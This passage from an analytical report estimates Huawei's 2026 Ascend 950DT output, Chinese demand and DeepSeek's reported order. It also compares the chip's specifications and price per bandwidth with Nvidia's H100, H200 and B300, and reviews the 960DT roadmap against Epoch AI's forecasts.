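Epoch AI notes that its 2026 total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because half of the total is itself a reported Huawei plan.

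Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. It dates from before the autumn, and in late November no Chinese manufacturer was yet mass-producing HBM. Small-scale production might still supply enough memory for tens of thousands of chips. Huawei therefore probably either made fewer than 320,000 950DTs in 2026 or got more of the memory from the grey market than Epoch AI assumed.

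Epoch AI also assumes that memory is the tightest limit, and says its figures are upper bounds if processor dies or packaging run short first. Processor dies may be scarce. Yu Chengdong, who heads Huawei's phone business, said China's advanced chipmaking capacity could not meet the demand for both phones and AI chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that SMIC would have plenty of capacity for Ascend dies, but it did not expect half of the year's chips to have no HBM.

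Even if the estimate is right, Huawei's output would be small next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 4% of that, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

### Demand in China

Xu told journalists that Ascend was far from meeting Chinese demand, that Huawei's suppliers should hurry up and produce more, and that the company had no plans for a full expansion abroad for now, according to 虎嗅网. In September, Shilov (2026) described the decision as good news for AMD and Nvidia in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

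Huawei has an interest in saying that its chips are in demand, but the price of the older 910C supports the claim. According to Reuters, the price rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 in September. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that none were left. At 110,000 yuan, the 910C provides 29 MB/s of memory bandwidth per yuan, compared with 16 for the 950DT at 250,000 yuan. A customer who doesn't need FP8 or faster links between chips has good reason to prefer the 910C.

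Some of the unmet demand goes to smaller Chinese chipmakers. One of them, Iluvatar CoreX, doubled its shipments to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to 100,000 chips this year and gave up some chips meant for its own use, according to a Reuters source.

Xu also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could collect, but Huawei gave no market shares. According to IDC, Nvidia was still ahead in 2025, when it shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million cards sold in China. Xu's claim is plausible for new sales in 2026. Nvidia reported that the H200s it shipped to China under US licences brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or under $890 million. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips, while Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei averages 375,000 a quarter. But Huawei has little way of counting smuggled Nvidia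 chips or those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### DeepSeek's 160,000 chips

DeepSeek's order equals half of the 950DTs estimated for 2026, or two thirds of the number with Chinese HBM, so it could affect other customers' deliveries.

DeepSeek's reported purchase of 160,000 chips equals half of the estimated 2026 output, but some may arrive after 2026. 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says the pace depends on supply and that full delivery could take more than a year. If Huawei delivered the chips evenly over 15 months from October, about 32,000 would arrive in 2026, a tenth of that output.

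The order can't confirm the production estimate either. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports it only as a plan, citing people familiar with the matter, and the plan is compatible with Huawei making either 100,000 or 400,000 chips in 2026. The plan does suggest that DeepSeek expects Huawei to keep making the 950DT, or something better, well into 2027.

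### The 950DT and three Nvidia chips

The B300, an improved version of Blackwell, makes up much of Nvidia's production in 2026. The H100 and H200 are older. All rates in the table are peak rates:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | 1.0 PFLOPS | 2.0 PFLOPS | 2.0 PFLOPS | about 4.5 PFLOPS |
| FP4 arithmetic | 2.0 PFLOPS | no native support | no native support | 13.5 PFLOPS |
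| Memory | 96 or 144 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8.0 TB/s |
| Estimated price | $20,000 to $37,000 | – | – | $40,000 |

The prices come from Epoch AI and Reuters, which do not give any for the two older Nvidia chips.

The H100 has about twice the 950DT's FP8 rate from a similar amount of silicon. The 950's two compute dies measure about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, and the H100 is a single die close to the 850-square-millimetre limit. The H100's die also includes its input and output circuits, which Huawei puts on separate dies. The difference in speed must therefore come from how densely the manufacturer can pack transistors, how fast they run and how the designers use them. Huawei gives much of the 950's area to vector work, which adds little to the peak rate.

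Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 than it used in the 910C to improve yield. At the defect density in Epoch AI's earlier example, about 35% of the 950's dies would work, compared with 18% of dies the size of the 910C's. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get over three times as many working dies per wafer.

The B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT in FP8 and about 6.75 times as fast in FP4. The FP8 gap is partly due to the B300's two full-sized dies, which give it about twice as much silicon. The gap is wider in FP4 because the B300 runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while the 950DT runs only twice as fast. Customers whose models lose too much accuracy in 4-bit arithmetic would see a gap closer to 4.5 times.

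The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Both chips get about 1 TB/s from each HBM stack, and the B300 has eight stacks to the 950DT's four. Bandwidth depends mostly on the stacks, so Nvidia's better transistors don't help here.

Memory bandwidth limits decode speed for a single user. The model from the earlier examples, with 40 GB of weights, would generate up to 100 tokens per second on the 950DT, 120 on the H200 and 200 on the B300. The 950DT is a fairly close substitute for the H200 in decode, but takes about twice as long in prefill.

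### Bandwidth for the money

Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, and found that it tied with the B300 in bandwidth per dollar. The price that Reuters reported in September, more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), undoes the tie:

| Chip and price | Bandwidth per dollar | FP4 arithmetic per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 950DT at $16,000, implied by a report of DeepSeek's order | 0.25 GB/s | 0.13 TFLOPS |
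| 950DT at $20,000, assumed by Epoch AI | 0.20 GB/s | 0.10 TFLOPS |
| 950DT at $37,255, from Reuters | 0.11 GB/s | 0.05 TFLOPS |
| B300 at $40,000 | 0.20 GB/s | 0.34 TFLOPS |

At the September price, the B300 gives almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar as the 950DT and more than six times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar. A large customer with a discount might still do better with the 950DT for decode.

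Few Chinese companies can choose between the 950DT and Nvidia's B300, because they cannot legally buy a B300, so they have to compare the 950DT with other Chinese chips or with whatever Nvidia hardware they can find through brokers. The September price is probably a better measure of how scarce AI chips are in China than of what the 950DT would cost in an open market.

### Reasons to expect Huawei to stay behind

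Epoch AI argues that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, mainly because SMIC probably can't get past a 5-nanometre-class process this decade without the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20% denser.

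Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in 2027 and nearly double it again in 2028, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Both use more silicon per chip and make defects more likely.

Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. Huawei is starting with its phone chips, which are small and run cool. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip with this technique until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack denser circuits in its Feynman generation.

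Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese manufacturers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. But by then Nvidia's chips would perform nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. Chinese HBM alone would therefore still limit Huawei to about 1% of Nvidia's computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese manufacturers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11%.

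These forecasts depend on many guesses about factories that manufacturers have yet to build or fill, but even large errors would not close the gap. If Chinese HBM production in 2028 were five times what Epoch AI expects, Huawei would still be at about 5%.

Software probably widens the gap in practice. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements of an Nvidia Blackwell rack that produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, at the same speed per user. The choice of software made nearly a fivefold difference even on Nvidia's mature platform, so a customer who moves to Huawei's CANN software could easily lose more to poor software than to the slower chip. Huawei can also gain a lot by improving its software, without making better chips.

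### Reasons the gap may matter less

A Chinese AI company mainly needs enough computing power for its own models, and it can get this by joining many weaker chips. Huawei claims that its SuperPoDs make such clusters much more efficient. In its simulations, a cluster of 100,000 cards used 2.75 times as large a share of its peak computing power in training when built from 4,096-chip SuperPoDs instead of ordinary eight-card servers, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). Another Huawei executive at the same conference described an improvement from 20% to 35%, a factor of only 1.75, according to 李's *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (2026).

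The lower figure is easier to believe. Huawei says communication takes more than 40% of training time in the ordinary cluster. If the share is 43%, eliminating communication time entirely would make training 1.75 times as fast. A 2.75-fold speedup would require communication to take up at least 64% of training time.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said in June that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese AI cards, according to 华侨网, which didn't say who made the cards. The training run is still some evidence that a company can train a very large model without Nvidia if it has enough chips and engineers.

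Large clusters let one company assemble a powerful machine, but they leave fewer chips for everyone else because they don't increase the total supply.

Export controls protect Huawei from its strongest competitor. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after July included no revenue from data-centre computing in China, and the company warned investors that its absence was helping rivals win customers and developers. Those developers also improve Huawei's software. According to 虎嗅网, DeepSeek has published tools that let programmers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Ascend chips, so other companies have less code to rewrite. Huawei says outsiders now make up 61% of the developers of its CANN software, although the number of developers is weak evidence of the software's quality.

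Customers pay for this protection, since Huawei can raise prices sharply and still expect to sell every chip.

Both cases can be right. Huawei may well supply the chips for several leading Chinese models while China as a whole has far less computing power than the United States. The shortage would then lead mainly to higher prices, slower services and fewer experiments.

### The Ascend 960DT arrives early

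On 17 September, two weeks before the 950 cloud service opened, Huawei announced that the 950DT's successor would be ready in the first quarter of 2027. This is three quarters earlier than planned, as Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, notes. The 960PR, for prefill, is due in the third quarter. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the planned specifications:

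| Chip | Planned date | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 PFLOPS | 14 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 PFLOPS | 28 PFLOPS | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

If the figures are right, the 960PR is twice as fast as the 960DT in FP4, so the two probably won't share a processor as the 950s do.

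The new dates and rates make Epoch AI's forecast look somewhat too pessimistic about individual chips. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in FP4 to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, based on comparing Rubin's 35 PFLOPS with the Ascend 950. Against the 960DT, the lead would be just under nine times. The 970 would be slightly faster than the B300 in FP4, about three years after the B300 came out, but still slower in FP8.

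To connect its chips, Huawei's 960 SuperPoD will use 5,500 larger optical units placed close to the processors instead of 48,000 ordinary optical modules. According to 财经网, this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips, and doubles the time the system runs between failures.

The 950DT could therefore be Huawei's best chip for only three to six months after its cloud launch. But the 960DT may not be available in quantity as soon as it is "ready". AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) calls the "ready" date a launch, and when Huawei launched the 950PR in March 2026, Reuters' sources did not expect full shipments until the second half of the year. If the 960DT follows the same pattern, most customers who want a fast decode chip in the first half of 2027 will still get a 950DT.

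Huawei also has a reason to keep making the older chip after that. According to Epoch AI, SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950, so doubling the arithmetic probably takes about twice the silicon. The 960DT also needs three times as much memory as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei would get about four times as much Chinese HBM in 2027 as in 2026, which it could use in either of two ways:

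| Use of the Chinese HBM in 2027 | Chips | Total FP8 arithmetic | Total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT with 96 GB | about 960,000 | 960 EFLOPS | 3.8 million TB/s |
| 960DT with 288 GB | about 320,000 | 640 EFLOPS | 3.1 million TB/s |

As long as memory is scarcer than processor dies, Huawei can get 50% more computing power and about 25% more bandwidth from the same amount of HBM by making the 950DT instead of the 960DT. The 960DT is better for customers who need high speed for each user or want to fit a large model onto fewer chips. Huawei could also release a 960DT with less memory, which would remove much of the 950DT's advantage.
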